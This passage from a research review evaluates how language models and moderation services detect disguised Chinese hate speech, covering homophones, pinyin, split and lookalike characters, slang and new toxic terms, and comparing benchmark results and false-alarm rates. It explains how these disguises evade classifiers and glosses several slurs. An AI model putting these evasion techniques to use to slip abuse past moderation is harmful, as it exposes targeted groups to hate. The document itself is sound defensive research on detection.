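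Guo and colleagues tested the idea again on their RedNote comments and found a clearer benefit. Pinyin without tones reduced GPT-4o's misses from 141 to 125 and raised its false alarms from 6 to 9. For Qwen2.5-32B, misses fell from 119 to 105 and false alarms rose from 37 to 39. Both models gained about 2.5 points of accuracy, or 12 to 13 more correct answers out of 500. They describe this as recovering much of the lost accuracy, but without plainly spelled versions of the comments they could not measure how much the disguises had lowered accuracy. They did not test the method on ordinary comments, where Xiao and colleagues had found a loss.

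The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that pinyin helped GPT-4o a little with disguised text. The models that lost accuracy were smaller, older ones fine-tuned on COLD.

Pinyin cannot replace characters, because it removes some of the distinctions between them. On Xiao and colleagues' original sentences, the three small fine-tuned language models scored between 0.61 and 0.64 with pinyin alone, and about 0.69 or 0.70 with characters and Chinese instructions. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) compares models trained on characters with models trained on pinyin that included tone marks. In a test of 1,000 pairs with overlapping pronunciations, 229 became identical in pinyin and could not be told apart. On the remaining pairs, the character model was right 96% of the time and the pinyin models 89%.

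Recent models can also recognize many pronunciations without help. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, asked models to choose which of two characters sounded exactly like a third. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right more than 90% of the time when the wrong choice had a different consonant or vowel, but only 73% when only the tone differed. Guessing would give 50%. This weakness on tone should matter little for detecting disguised spellings, which often ignore tone.

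Knowing that two characters sound alike is easier than noticing that one stands for the other in a comment. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) investigated how models do this by altering known internet homophones and checking whether the models could still restore the original words. According to Ji and colleagues, that work and a related study show that models rely on memorised substitutions and do much worse on controlled or uncommon ones. This would explain why a model recognises a popular abbreviation but not a pun that one person invented.

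### Training on disguised examples

Another remedy is to include disguised sentences in the training data. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, made 10,000 such sentences from COLD and called the result HED-COLD. They worked in four steps:

1. They typed words into Google's Chinese input software and collected up to three alternatives for each. Some came from typing by pinyin and others from wubi, a typing method based on the shape of characters.
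2. They replaced words in COLD sentences with these alternatives. For example, 湖南 (*húnán*), a province, became 糊蝻 (*húnǎn*), which differs only in the tone of the second character.
3. They used software to rearrange the order of clauses, to add variety.
4. They discarded sentences whose meaning had changed too much, according to a model that measures how similar two sentences are. In a manual check of a 10% sample, about 96% had kept their meaning and tone.

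Wu and colleagues then trained detectors on 25,726 ordinary COLD texts and 7,000 altered ones, teaching them to give the same label to both versions of a sentence. They tested the detectors on COLD's ordinary test set and on 3,000 altered sentences. The table shows accuracy after training on COLD alone, then after training on both.

| Model | Ordinary COLD test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.5% → 82.2% | 80.7% → 82.8% |
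| RoBERTa | 82.4% → 83.8% | 81.4% → 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% → 82.7% | 72.3% → 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% → 82.1% | 52.4% → 84.9% |

Before the new training, BERT and RoBERTa were only about one point less accurate on the altered sentences than on the unaltered ones, and the training improved their accuracy on the altered sentences by about two points. The Qwen models gained much more, but they also improved on ordinary text. Before the new training, Qwen2.5-3B was less accurate on COLD than a detector that labeled every text inoffensive, which would have been right 60% of the time, so much of its improvement probably came from starting with a badly trained model.

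Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with every step of their method except the homophone replacements. Its accuracy on the altered test was 80.2%, compared with 72.3% after training on COLD alone and 85.8% with the full method. More than half of the gain therefore came from the other steps.

This remedy did not increase false alarms when tested on ordinary text. The published precision and recall, combined with the size of each class in COLD's test set, imply that BERT's false-alarm rate changed from 22% to 21%. RoBERTa's fell from 20% to 13%, but its miss rate on ordinary text rose from 13.5% to 21.6%. A platform that adopted the method would need to check both rates, because the small rise in accuracy does not show this trade-off.

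ToxiCloakCN is a more independent test because its sentences come from a different dataset and its replacements from a different dictionary. Wu and colleagues report that Mistral's macro-F1 on the homophones rose from 0.547 to 0.718, but Xiao and colleagues had already measured 0.669 for Mistral trained on COLD. The four fine-tuned models gained between 0.04 and 0.08 over the scores Xiao and colleagues published. Scores on the original sentences also rose slightly.

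Neither test includes disguises that people wrote, or harmless puns such as "Miss Li". HED-COLD contains harmless altered sentences, but they are ordinary remarks with some characters replaced. Yang and colleagues object more generally that this kind of training depends on knowing all the possible disguises in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries may miss ambiguous pronunciations and informal spellings.

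### Restoring the hidden word

Instead of changing the detector, through more training or through built-in features for sound and shape like those of Liu and colleagues, a developer can try to restore the original words before the detector sees the text. Ren and colleagues describe the simplest version, which converts both the post and a word list to pinyin and looks for matches. *Breaking the Cloak!* adds a check on whether each match makes sense. The method has four steps:

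1. Link every pair of characters that share a pronunciation, ignoring tone. Also link sounds that speakers of some dialects confuse, such as *n* and *l*, *zh* and *z*, or endings in *-n* and *-ng*. The result is a network called a homophone graph.
2. Prepare a lexicon of toxic words in their normal spelling.
3. Compare every string of characters in the post with the lexicon entries of the same length. If each character is linked to the corresponding character in a toxic word, the string becomes a candidate.
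4. Use a language model to compare the probability of the text with and without each replacement. Make the replacement that raises the probability most, then recalculate the others in the new context. Stop when no replacement makes the text more probable.

The third step marks 干净 ("clean") as a possible substitute for 杠精 ("troll"). In a sentence about a tidy room, "troll" would be very improbable, so the fourth step should leave 干净 unchanged. The method needs no training and can use either BERT, which scores one character at a time, or a large language model, which scores the whole sentence.

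The next table shows how well the method found disguised characters in ToxiCloakCN sentences.

| Method | Share of disguised characters found | Share of flagged characters that were disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 93% | 11% |
| Matching and BERT | 60% | 84% |
| Matching and a large model | 69% | 91% |

Matching by sound alone misses only 7% of the disguised characters, but it is unusable because it would change about 19% of the characters that were already correct. Adding the large model reduces that share to 0.2% but raises the share of disguised characters missed to 31%.

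The version with a large model produced exactly the right output for 81% of the sentences, compared with 64% for a general Chinese spelling corrector and 25% for GPT-4o when asked to correct disguised words. The published scores imply that at least 59% of the sentences contained nothing to restore, so GPT-4o must have changed many that it should have left alone. Strict scoring makes all the methods look somewhat worse than they are. For example, the method restored a disguised 女生 ("girl") as 女性 ("woman") in one sentence, which counts as an error but hardly affects the meaning.

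Three human judges rated the results for 200 sentences and found that 89% had no disguise left. They did not assess whether the method had damaged harmless words.

False alarms therefore received more attention here than in the work on pinyin prompts, but only at the level of characters. *Breaking the Cloak!* counts wrong changes in the same collection of sentences, which is full of insults and arguments about social groups. It does not measure how often a detector would wrongly flag ordinary posts after restoration. A wrong restoration could do particular harm by putting an insult into a post that had none. The researchers recommend that a person check every flagged post.

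The test conditions were also favourable. Only 2.6% of the characters were disguised, compared with about 30% in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, so the language model had mostly intact context. The researchers took the lexicon from the same list of insults they had used to choose which words to disguise. On a platform, some disguised words would be missing from the lexicon, and the method could not restore them.

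Improving the other parts does not solve this. When the researchers expanded the graph from 3,613 characters to nearly 21,000, F1 for restoring whole sentences fell from 70.0 to 68.4. Newer Qwen3.5 models did slightly worse than the older Baichuan2 model in the main experiment. *Breaking the Cloak!* points out that pronunciations change slowly while toxic vocabulary changes quickly, so the lexicon is the part that needs regular updating.

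The method also requires the disguise to have the same number of characters as the original, which rules out pinyin initials and many emoji. Because it ignores word boundaries, it could find the insult hidden in 大厦避风了. But the visible sentence is natural, so the language model might well leave it unchanged. The context check works best when the disguise makes the sentence nonsensical, which is also when a human reader would notice it most easily.

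### From artificial replacements to real posts

Replacing words artificially can show that spelling alone lowers a detector's score, and it allows a fair comparison of detectors on the same disguises. It cannot predict what share of hate speech a detector would miss on a platform. Disguises made by rule are too easy in one respect, because they stay close to the original sound. Wan and colleagues compared the pinyin of coded words in real reviews with the pinyin of the intended words, counting differences in letters and tones. On average, the number of differences was 30% of the length of the original when the coded word's characters made no sense together, and 49% when they formed a real expression. A dictionary of exact homophones would not generate many of these coded words.

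In another respect, rule-made disguises are harder to detect than real ones. A person who disguises one insult usually leaves the rest of the sentence readable, whereas ToxiCloakCN alters nearly a third of it. The two differences affect scores in opposite directions, so a score on artificial text could understate or overstate how well a detector handles real disguises.

The share of hateful posts that a detector misses on a platform also depends on how common disguises are. Suppose a detector misses 30% of plainly spelled hateful posts and 55% of disguised ones. Its overall miss rate is 32.5% if one hateful post in ten is disguised, and 42.5% if half are. No experiment described here measured what proportion of hateful posts are disguised.

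Rarity also makes it difficult to search for disguises directly. When Wan and colleagues asked models to identify coded reviews, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% of them, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded. But coded reviews made up 12% of that collection, compared with 0.35% of the restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues read without searching for known codes. If the model missed coded reviews and wrongly flagged others at the same rates there, only about 8% of the reviews it flagged would be coded.

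These experiments also did not test matching English sentences respelled by sound at the same rate, so they cannot show that the losses of up to 0.07 in ToxiCloakCN are specific to Chinese. An English detector might lose as much if the same share of words were respelled.

A better design would take disguised words that people had actually written and have native speakers restore the plain spelling, so that both versions were realistic. Wan and colleagues did this for a different task, predicting a reviewer's star rating. The table shows the average squared error, where lower is better.

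| Model | Review as written | Coded words restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.27 |

Restoring the words helped the two small models a great deal, GPT-5-mini somewhat, and the other two large models hardly at all. The large models may have understood the codes, or they may have relied on the rest of the review. Many of the codes also carried no opinion. The most common was 滴, a cute respelling of 的, a grammatical word roughly like "of". In a hateful comment, the disguised word may be the only evidence of hostility, so restoring it could make a much larger difference.

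## Controlled experiments: characters altered in shape

A detector can use pinyin to recover many homophones, but restoring split characters, such as 木又寸 for 树 ("tree"), requires information about what characters look like. Most language models don't take the shapes of characters as input, though they can learn something about them from text. *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 had some, but limited, knowledge of characters' components, layout and strokes even without images.

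### The same post in several versions

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much changing the shape of characters affects moderation decisions. It used 980 posts from STATE ToxiCN, CNTP and the RedNote comments that Guo and colleagues collected. The RedNote comments already contain homophones, so some of the "original" posts were disguised before the experiment began. The results therefore show the added effect of changing characters' shapes, not the full difference between plain and disguised text.

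Each post has one of four labels. Hostile posts attack a group, abusive posts attack a person or nobody in particular, benign posts do neither, and context-dependent posts are too unclear to judge. Hostile and abusive posts count as harmful. A false alarm is a benign or context-dependent post that a model labels as harmful.

Annotators marked the words that decide the label. In 可别给我带上,我不讨厌东北人 ("don't lump me in with that, I don't dislike people from the Northeast"), they marked 不讨厌东北人 ("don't dislike people from the Northeast"). Software then altered characters in the marked words only, in the surrounding words only, or in both. It either split a character into its components, so that 加 ("add") became 力口, or replaced it with similar-looking symbols from other scripts, such as the two Japanese letters カロ.

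For closer comparisons, the researchers selected 157 posts that have as many alterable characters inside the decisive words as outside them. Twelve models judged the posts as text, and the ten that accept images also judged pictures of them. Each model had to transcribe the post, restore the intended message, explain its meaning briefly and choose a label.

### How a 24% loss becomes a five-point fall

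Across 176,916 pairs of original and altered posts, altering the shape of characters raised the miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.7. Accuracy on the four labels fell by 5.0 points. When the models were right about an original post, they were also right about the altered version 75.7% of the time.

A loss of 24.3% sounds much worse than a fall of five points, but both describe the same answers. The results for the four labels, weighted by the number of pairs, imply that the models were right about 50.3% of the original posts and 45.3% of the altered ones. For every 1,000 pairs, that gives these numbers:

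| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 381 | 122 | 503 |
| Wrong before | 72 | 425 | 497 |
| Total | 453 | 547 | 1,000 |

Of the models' 503 correct decisions, 122 (24.3%) became wrong. But 72 wrong decisions became correct, so the net loss was 50 in 1,000, or 5.0 percentage points.

The 72 gains probably do not reflect better understanding. When a model changes a wrong answer, one of the three other labels is correct, so it can gain by chance. Accuracy on context-dependent posts rose from 5.9% to 10.1%, perhaps because a model is more likely to label a post unclear when it is hard to read.

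Some of the 122 losses may also have little to do with shape, since models can change their answers when they read the same text twice. Wang and colleagues do not report how often that happened. It cannot explain most of the loss, however, because altering more of the post did more damage:

| Words altered | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding words only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
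| Decisive words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering the decisive words harmed the models' performance more than altering other words, and the difference hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the share of characters altered. Yet 18% of the models' correct decisions became wrong even when only other words were altered. Evidently, the models also use the rest of the post, or unusual characters anywhere in a post cause errors.

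All the pairs come from 980 posts, so their number makes the results look more precise than they are. After accounting for this, the 95% interval for the fall in accuracy is 4.0 to 5.9 points. The models differ from one another by much more than this. The next table shows what share of their correct decisions some models kept on the 157 balanced posts when all alterable characters were changed.

| Model | Split characters | Symbols from other scripts |
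|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models remain brittle. Most do, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview almost always kept its correct decisions when characters were only split. Language models can therefore do better with Chinese than the average loss suggests, and a platform's losses would depend heavily on which model it used.

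The models' transcriptions and restored messages help locate the errors. In 25% of the altered cases, the transcription differed too much from the visible text. In another 12%, the transcription was good enough but the restored message was not. In 33%, the model restored the message but chose a different label from the benchmark's. Only 30% of the answers were right at every step. The models chose the right label in 45% of cases, so about a third of their correct labels came with a faulty transcription or restoration. These shares depend on how strictly one compares the texts, but they fit Xiao and colleagues' finding that a model could correctly label a sentence containing homophones without recovering the disguised word.

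### How well people did

Two annotators tested whether people could still read the altered characters. Each saw 572 altered forms and wrote down the original character. They were right 99.13% of the time, with ten errors in 1,144 answers.

This figure and the models' 75.7% measure different tasks, so they are not comparable. The annotators restored one character at a time and did not have to decide whether a post was harmful. Nobody measured how often people would change their labels after reading a whole altered post. The researchers had also removed forms they considered unrecognisable. The perfect score on forms that used symbols from other scripts comes from only about 30 of the 572 forms, judging by the published percentages.

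Comparing the two kinds of alteration gives some further evidence of a gap between people and models. Across 200 pairs, annotators favoured the version with symbols from other scripts in 148 and the version with split characters in 20, whereas models reading text did worse on the other-script symbols. However, "favoured" is a vague measure, and the annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41).

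Annotators agreed even less about the labels. Two of them labelled all 980 posts independently, and their kappa was 0.333 before reviewers settled the differences. If they used the four labels in roughly the same proportions as the final version does, they gave the same label to only about 56% of the posts. The models scored 50.3% on the original posts, not far below that, so much of their apparent error may be ordinary disagreement of the kind found between people.

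This matters less for the comparison between versions, because both versions of a post carry the same label, but it does affect what counts as a lost decision. When a model moves a disputed post from "hostile" to "abusive", it loses a correct answer even though a moderator might remove the post either way. The miss rate doesn't count such changes, so its rise of 6.1 points is better evidence of harm than the 24.3%.

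### Warning the model, or showing it a picture

A simple remedy is to warn the model that a post may contain disguised characters. Another is to show it the post as an image, because the Japanese カ and the Chinese 力 look almost the same, although software stores them as unrelated symbols. The table gives the average share of correct decisions kept on the 157 balanced posts.

| Format and instructions | Split characters | Symbols from other scripts |
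|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary instructions | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text, with a warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Image, ordinary instructions | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image, with a warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The warning added between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The effect may have been small partly because the ordinary instructions already told models to expect noisy or mixed-script text and to recover the intended message. The warning helped some models much more when all alterable characters had changed. With it, GPT-5.5 kept 76.8% of its correct decisions on other-script symbols, up from 66.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 58.1%, down from 62.8%. For the two Intern models, adding examples of altered characters to the text instructions worked less well than the warning alone.

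Models did better with pictures than with text on symbols from other scripts, but worse on split characters. The text averages include two DeepSeek models that took no images, but excluding them makes little difference. With text, the other ten models kept 82.6% on split characters and 76.1% on other-script symbols. With pictures, the first figure was 4.5 points lower and the second was 4.6 points higher. Their accuracy on unaltered posts was about 64% in both formats.

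This is probably because a picture restores the resemblance between カ and 力, whereas a split character still looks split. The model has to read its parts correctly and then join them, and reading an image adds a chance of error. The typeface can also matter. With the warning in place, the Intern models kept 76.5% of their correct decisions on other-script symbols when the typeface was plain, but only 63.3% when it had serifs. Converting every post to an image would therefore fix some errors but introduce others. A platform could convert only posts that contain symbols from other scripts, which software can find easily, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

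### Shape compared with sound and meaning

SinoGlyphBench covers only changes of shape. The CNTP dataset, also called ToxiBenchCN (Yang et al., 2025), allows a comparison with other disguises. Yang and colleagues took 2,533 toxic sentences from ToxiCN and had GPT-4o-mini pick out the toxic words. Human annotators judged it correct in 98.6% of cases. Software then disguised those words in eight ways, altering about 28% of the characters in a sentence. The final dataset has 20,087 disguised sentences.

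Nine models labelled the sentences. The table gives their average miss rate when the instructions were in Chinese, calculated from the published scores.

| Disguise | Based on | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional characters | Shape | 10% |
| None | | 14% |
| Full pinyin | Sound | 21% |
| Characters in a different order | Meaning | 23% |
| Emoji | Meaning | 26% |
| Split characters | Shape | 31% |
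| Lookalike characters | Shape | 31% |
| Pinyin initials | Sound | 43% |
| Homophones | Sound | 49% |

Homophones were the most effective disguise, although annotators had rated them easier to read than split characters. This result, together with evidence from restaurant reviews that writers alter sound more often than shape, is a reason to treat sound as the larger problem. Traditional characters hid nothing from these models, which were presumably trained on both scripts, so a disguise that defeats a word list may not work against a newer detector.

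Part of the miss rate comes from the instructions, which were to mark a text harmless if its meaning was unclear and it contained no insult or discrimination. A model that could not read a disguised word was therefore following instructions when it marked the sentence harmless. English instructions raised the average miss rate on disguised sentences from 29% to 42%, and GPT-4o's from 27% to 56%.

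Splitting characters raised the miss rate by 17 points in CNTP. The nearest figure in SinoGlyphBench is 12.5 points, for posts in which both the decisive and the surrounding words were changed. The models in CNTP are older, and the two datasets differ in labels and instructions, so the figures do not show how much models improved between the two studies. Neither team altered English posts in a similar way. English writers can also use lookalike letters from other alphabets, and it is unknown whether the same models' accuracy would fall less on those.

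### Do disguised examples make a model flag ordinary text?

Yang and colleagues warn in their abstract that a few disguised examples, whether put in the instructions or used for fine-tuning, may make a model "overcorrect" and label much normal text toxic. Their results support the warning for only one of these methods. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini performed with each method, including a step-by-step prompt from the paper's appendix.

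| Method | Split characters caught | Pinyin initials caught | Emoji caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59% | 51% | 73% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples in the instructions | 87% | 92% | 88% | 4.0% |
| Step-by-step instructions | 97% | 94% | 94% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 98% | 99% | 95% | 30.6% |

Including examples in the instructions raised false-alarm rates only slightly, by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.2% to 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuning multiplied GPT-4o-mini's false alarms by eleven. One fine-tuned model flagged a comment in which the writer admired someone for running five kilometres a day and joked that the writer's own legs would break.

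The rise after fine-tuning is large, but its cause is uncertain. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the training examples included harmless sentences. If all the examples were toxic, the model could get every one right by always answering "toxic", which could explain the high false-alarm rate. The rate was 31.3% with 40 examples, little different from the rate with ten.

Training on disguised text does not always cause over-flagging. Wu and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa detectors on thousands of disguised sentences, both harmless and offensive, and the detectors raised no more false alarms than before. Over-flagging may therefore come from a small or one-sided set of examples rather than from disguised text itself.

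A more basic limitation of the false-alarm rates in the table is that CNTP's software disguised only toxic words, so the harmless test sentences apparently kept their writers' original spelling. A model that had learned to treat every odd spelling as toxic would catch nearly all the disguised sentences and still score well on ordinary ones. The test would need harmless sentences with disguised words to expose this shortcut. SinoGlyphBench contains such sentences, and changes of shape alone made the models tested on it raise more false alarms, even without extra training.

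Yang and colleagues did look for the shortcut in another way, by checking whether the models had understood the disguised words. Given ten examples in its instructions, GPT-4o-mini misread 73% of the split characters, 60% of the initials and 30% of the emoji they checked. In one sentence, it read a split form of 猴 ("monkey") as "dog" and half of the word for "discriminate" as a sexual insult. It labelled the sentence toxic, as the annotators had, but its reasons had little to do with the text.

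The step-by-step instructions reduced misreading to 48%, 39% and 13%. The steps were to look for signs of hostility, restore any disguised words and then decide. The instructions also named the types of disguise and gave examples, which may explain why they helped so much more than the general warning in SinoGlyphBench. Each percentage seems to be based on only a few dozen checked answers, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

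### Building shape and sound into a model

Instructions can only draw on what a model already knows. Another approach is to give the model the shape and sound of every character during training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ChineseBERT*, did this for a relative of BERT. It represents each character in four steps:

1. Look up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for the character itself, as BERT does.
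2. Draw the character in three typefaces as images of 24 by 24 pixels, and convert the pixels into a second vector.
3. Spell the character's pronunciation in pinyin, with a symbol for the tone, and convert the spelling into a third vector.
4. Join the three vectors and compress them into one, which the model then processes together with those of the other characters in the text.

In the third step, software uses context to choose among pronunciations. For instance, 乐 is *yuè* when it means "music" and *lè* when it means "happy". About 700 of the 7,000 most common characters have more than one pronunciation.

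This design should help more with homophones and similar-looking characters than with characters split into parts. Homophones have the same letters in their pinyin vectors, and 池 ("pond") shares most of its picture with 也 ("also"). But 木又寸 enters the model as three separate pictures, none of which looks like 树, so the model still has to learn that the three belong together.

Sun and colleagues tested the design on ordinary language tasks, not on toxic text. When finding names in a text, the model had an F1 of 79.8 without pictures or pinyin, 80.1 with pinyin alone, 80.5 with pictures alone and 81.7 with both. The gains are modest, as one would expect for correctly written text, where the characters already provide most of the information.

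*MMBERT* describes a detector built specifically for disguised Chinese hate speech. Software converts each post to speech and draws its words as images. Separate networks turn the speech and images into vectors that a BERT model can process alongside the text. Each layer combines the outputs of three smaller networks, one each for text, sound and images, using weights that the model learns. Early in training, the model learns to match the sound and image of a disguised sentence to the vectors of the undisguised text.

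The table gives accuracy for this model, for versions without sound or without images, and for two simpler models.

| Detector | ToxiCloakCN, disguised | ToxiCN | COLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.1% | 88.8% | 82.6% |
| ChineseBERT | 86.3% | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| MMBERT, text and images | 87.7% | 88.9% | 82.7% |
| MMBERT, text and sound | 91.2% | 90.1% | 83.1% |
| MMBERT, all three | 94.3% | 93.3% | 84.2% |

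(Accuracy is safer than F1 here, because some of the published F1 scores are higher than the precision and recall beside them allow.)

On disguised sentences, MMBERT was 8 points more accurate than ChineseBERT and 13 points more accurate than RoBERTa. On COLD, it led each of them by less than two points. Sound contributed more than images, but the disguised sentences came from the dataset by Xiao and colleagues, which uses homophones and emoji. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how useful images would be for characters altered in shape, and the MMBERT paper reports no separate test on such characters.

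MMBERT may not do as well elsewhere, for two reasons. It was trained on sentences disguised by the same rules as the test sentences, whereas people invent new disguises. The scores on ToxiCN are also surprisingly high for all the models. Li and colleagues measured 82.7% for RoBERTa on that dataset, six points below the figure in the table. The MMBERT experiments appear to have used test scores to choose the settings of the comparison models, which may account for part of the difference.

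The extra networks also slow the detector. MMBERT takes 6.3 milliseconds per post on a fast processor, compared with 3.5 for BERT, but is still fast enough for most uses.

MMBERT's remaining errors mostly have other causes. Its developers reviewed 50 misclassified posts from each test set and attributed 38% of the errors to missing cultural or regional knowledge. Another 32% involved sarcasm or people using insults about themselves, as in a post by a gay writer who jokingly called gay people disgusting. The characters in such a post are written correctly, so a picture or recording of them adds no new information.

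## Tests of slang and new words

Restoring disguised characters doesn't help detect an insult such as 井盖, "manhole cover", which is spelled correctly. Several research teams have tested whether models can interpret such words. The results depend heavily on how recent the model is and on whether the test presents the word in a sentence.

### 830 slang terms with explanations

In 2021, *SWSR* found only 39 Chinese terms in the multilingual word list Hatebase, but 4,251 in another, HurtLex. Bai and colleagues later compiled a lexicon of 830 hateful slang terms from online forums alongside STATE ToxiCN. Each entry names the groups that the term usually targets and explains how it came to be hostile. One entry, 4000+, is a curse because its Chinese reading, *sìqiān jiā* ("four thousand plus"), sounds similar to 死全家 (*sǐ quán jiā*), "may your whole family die".

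Bai and colleagues gave two of the terms, each in a sentence, to ShieldGemma-9B and DeepSeek-v3 and asked whether the term expressed hatred of a group. Neither model identified 默 ("silence") as a merged form of "black dog". ShieldGemma-9B interpreted it as a possible reference to a group associated with silence, and DeepSeek-v3 interpreted it as a possible name. DeepSeek-v3 did better with 冉闵, Ran Min. Its answer included his order to kill the Hu and the fact that some people regard him as a national hero. Two examples are too few to measure how well a model handles slang, but the difference is plausible because many books cover Ran Min and few are likely to explain the forum insult.

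In a larger test, Bai and colleagues compared the models' scores on the 502 test posts that contain slang with their scores on all 1,605 test posts. They used ten measures, which gave 60 comparisons for the six prompted models and 60 for the six fine-tuned models. The prompted models scored higher on the slang posts in 45 of their 60 comparisons, though GPT-4o scored lower on seven of the ten measures. The fine-tuned models scored lower on the slang posts in 44 of their 60. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100 under soft matching, which accepts roughly correct wording.

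| What the model must get right | Fine-tuned: all posts → slang posts | Prompted: all posts → slang posts |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 73.4 → 72.5 | 49.5 → 52.5 |
| Argument | 70.1 → 69.3 | 56.4 → 56.0 |
| Target and argument | 59.9 → 57.6 | 37.0 → 38.1 |
| Both, plus hateful or not | 50.5 → 51.2 | 29.4 → 31.3 |
| Full quadruple | 45.0 → 42.7 | 20.0 → 21.4 |

Bai and colleagues give two reasons for the prompted models' gains. Slang often names the target, which makes the target easier to find, and large models have the background knowledge to interpret the slang. The first reason fits the table well, because the average gain is largest on targets and there is none on arguments. They also suggest that posts with slang are more openly hateful than the rest, which fits the fine-tuned models' results. When these models had to judge hatefulness as well as find a target and argument, their score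 fell by 16% on all posts but only 11% on slang posts.

They attribute the fine-tuned models' losses partly to difficulty in naming the group. Requiring the correct group lowered these models' remaining score by 11% on all posts and 17% on slang posts. But a model automatically gets the group right when it correctly labels a pair as not hateful, and 36% of the pairs in the full test set are not hateful. If nearly all the pairs in the slang posts were hateful, the loss would rise from 11% to about 17% even if slang made the group no harder to name. The prompted models' loss was about 32% on both sets. If the slang posts did contain a larger share of hateful pairs, these models must have been better at naming the group in slang posts, which would support the explanation based on background knowledge.

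Most of the changes are under three points, and with only 502 posts, changes that small could be due to chance. The comparison also uses different posts, so it cannot separate the effect of slang from the effects of other differences between them. A cleaner test would replace the slang in each post with plain words and run the same model on both versions.

### How to decide that a new meaning is shared

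A word can be hostile in one forum and unknown elsewhere, so Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, wanted to include only toxic neologisms whose hostile sense is widely shared. They collected candidates from websites that explain internet slang, from ToxiCN and STATE ToxiCN, and from Weibo comments on contentious topics. For each candidate, they retrieved the top nine Google results and asked the large language model Qwen3-Max whether the results showed a harmful use. Four annotators then checked the terms and their explanations in two rounds, leaving 974 terms.

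Only some of these terms concern hate speech. The lexicon covers derogatory attacks, sensitive political topics, immoral behaviour, adult content and illegal activities. The derogatory terms include 安卓 ("Android"), which some people use for those they consider low-status, in contrast to owners of Apple phones. 开盒 ("open the box") means publishing somebody's private information and is listed under illegal activities.

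The search rule is easy to repeat and keeps out terms that only one annotator has heard of. But it shows only that somebody has explained a term's hostile sense online, which is weaker evidence than widespread use. A slang website can supply both the candidate term and one of the search results that confirm it. The rule also excludes new terms that nobody has written about yet.

### Looking a word up before judging

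Cui and colleagues then trained a detector called SeTox, based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. It works in four steps:

1. Read the post and find any term whose meaning is unclear or seems out of place.
2. Search the web for that term.
3. Read the results and work out which meaning fits the sentence.
4. Label the post safe or unsafe and explain why.

The training data had 1,595 sentences. Of these, 484 contained toxic terms from the lexicon and 511 contained harmless new words, such as *yyds*. The other 600 were ordinary safe and unsafe sentences, from which the model could learn when a search was unnecessary.

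One published example shows how search can help with new slang. The term 春山学 ("Spring Mountain studies") comes from a performance at China's televised New Year gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme against others. Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data ended in October 2023, made up a meaning for the term when used without search. SeTox looked the term up and identified it as an insult.

The main test had 624 sentences with new words, of which 490 were unsafe and 134 safe. A second test had 368 sentences without new words, including 164 that were openly hostile. The table's last column is calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. Only SeTox could search the web.

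| System | Unsafe sentences with new words caught | Openly hostile sentences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 0% | 0% |
| Perspective | 5.92% | 43% |
| Tencent | 16.53% | 39% |
| Aliyun, for comments | 21.22% | 32% |
| Aliyun, for user posts | 26.32% | Published scores conflict |
| GPT-4o | 55.82% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.10% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.40% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.84% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.83% | 93% |
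| SeTox | 92.86% | 90% |

The first five rows are commercial moderation services. Perspective is Google's toxicity-scoring service, which the company is shutting down, and Aliyun is Alibaba's cloud business. Each of the five flagged at most eight of the 134 safe sentences, so their main problem was missed cases. New words made detection much harder for Perspective and GPT-4o, but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash.

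### Why the commercial services caught so little

Baidu classified 134 of the 624 sentences with new words correctly, an accuracy of 21.47%. The set contained 134 safe sentences and Baidu flagged none of the unsafe ones, so it must have marked every sentence as safe. It did the same on the second test, where its accuracy of 55.43% equals the share of safe sentences (204 of 368).

This makes unfamiliar slang an unlikely explanation for Baidu's zero. A working moderation service should recognise at least one of 164 open attacks. More likely, the service was set to detect something else, or the researchers' software misread its output. A description of Baidu's service on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists insults and personal attacks among the things the service detects. The description comes from a third-party add-on, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the capability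 exists and was somehow inactive in the test.

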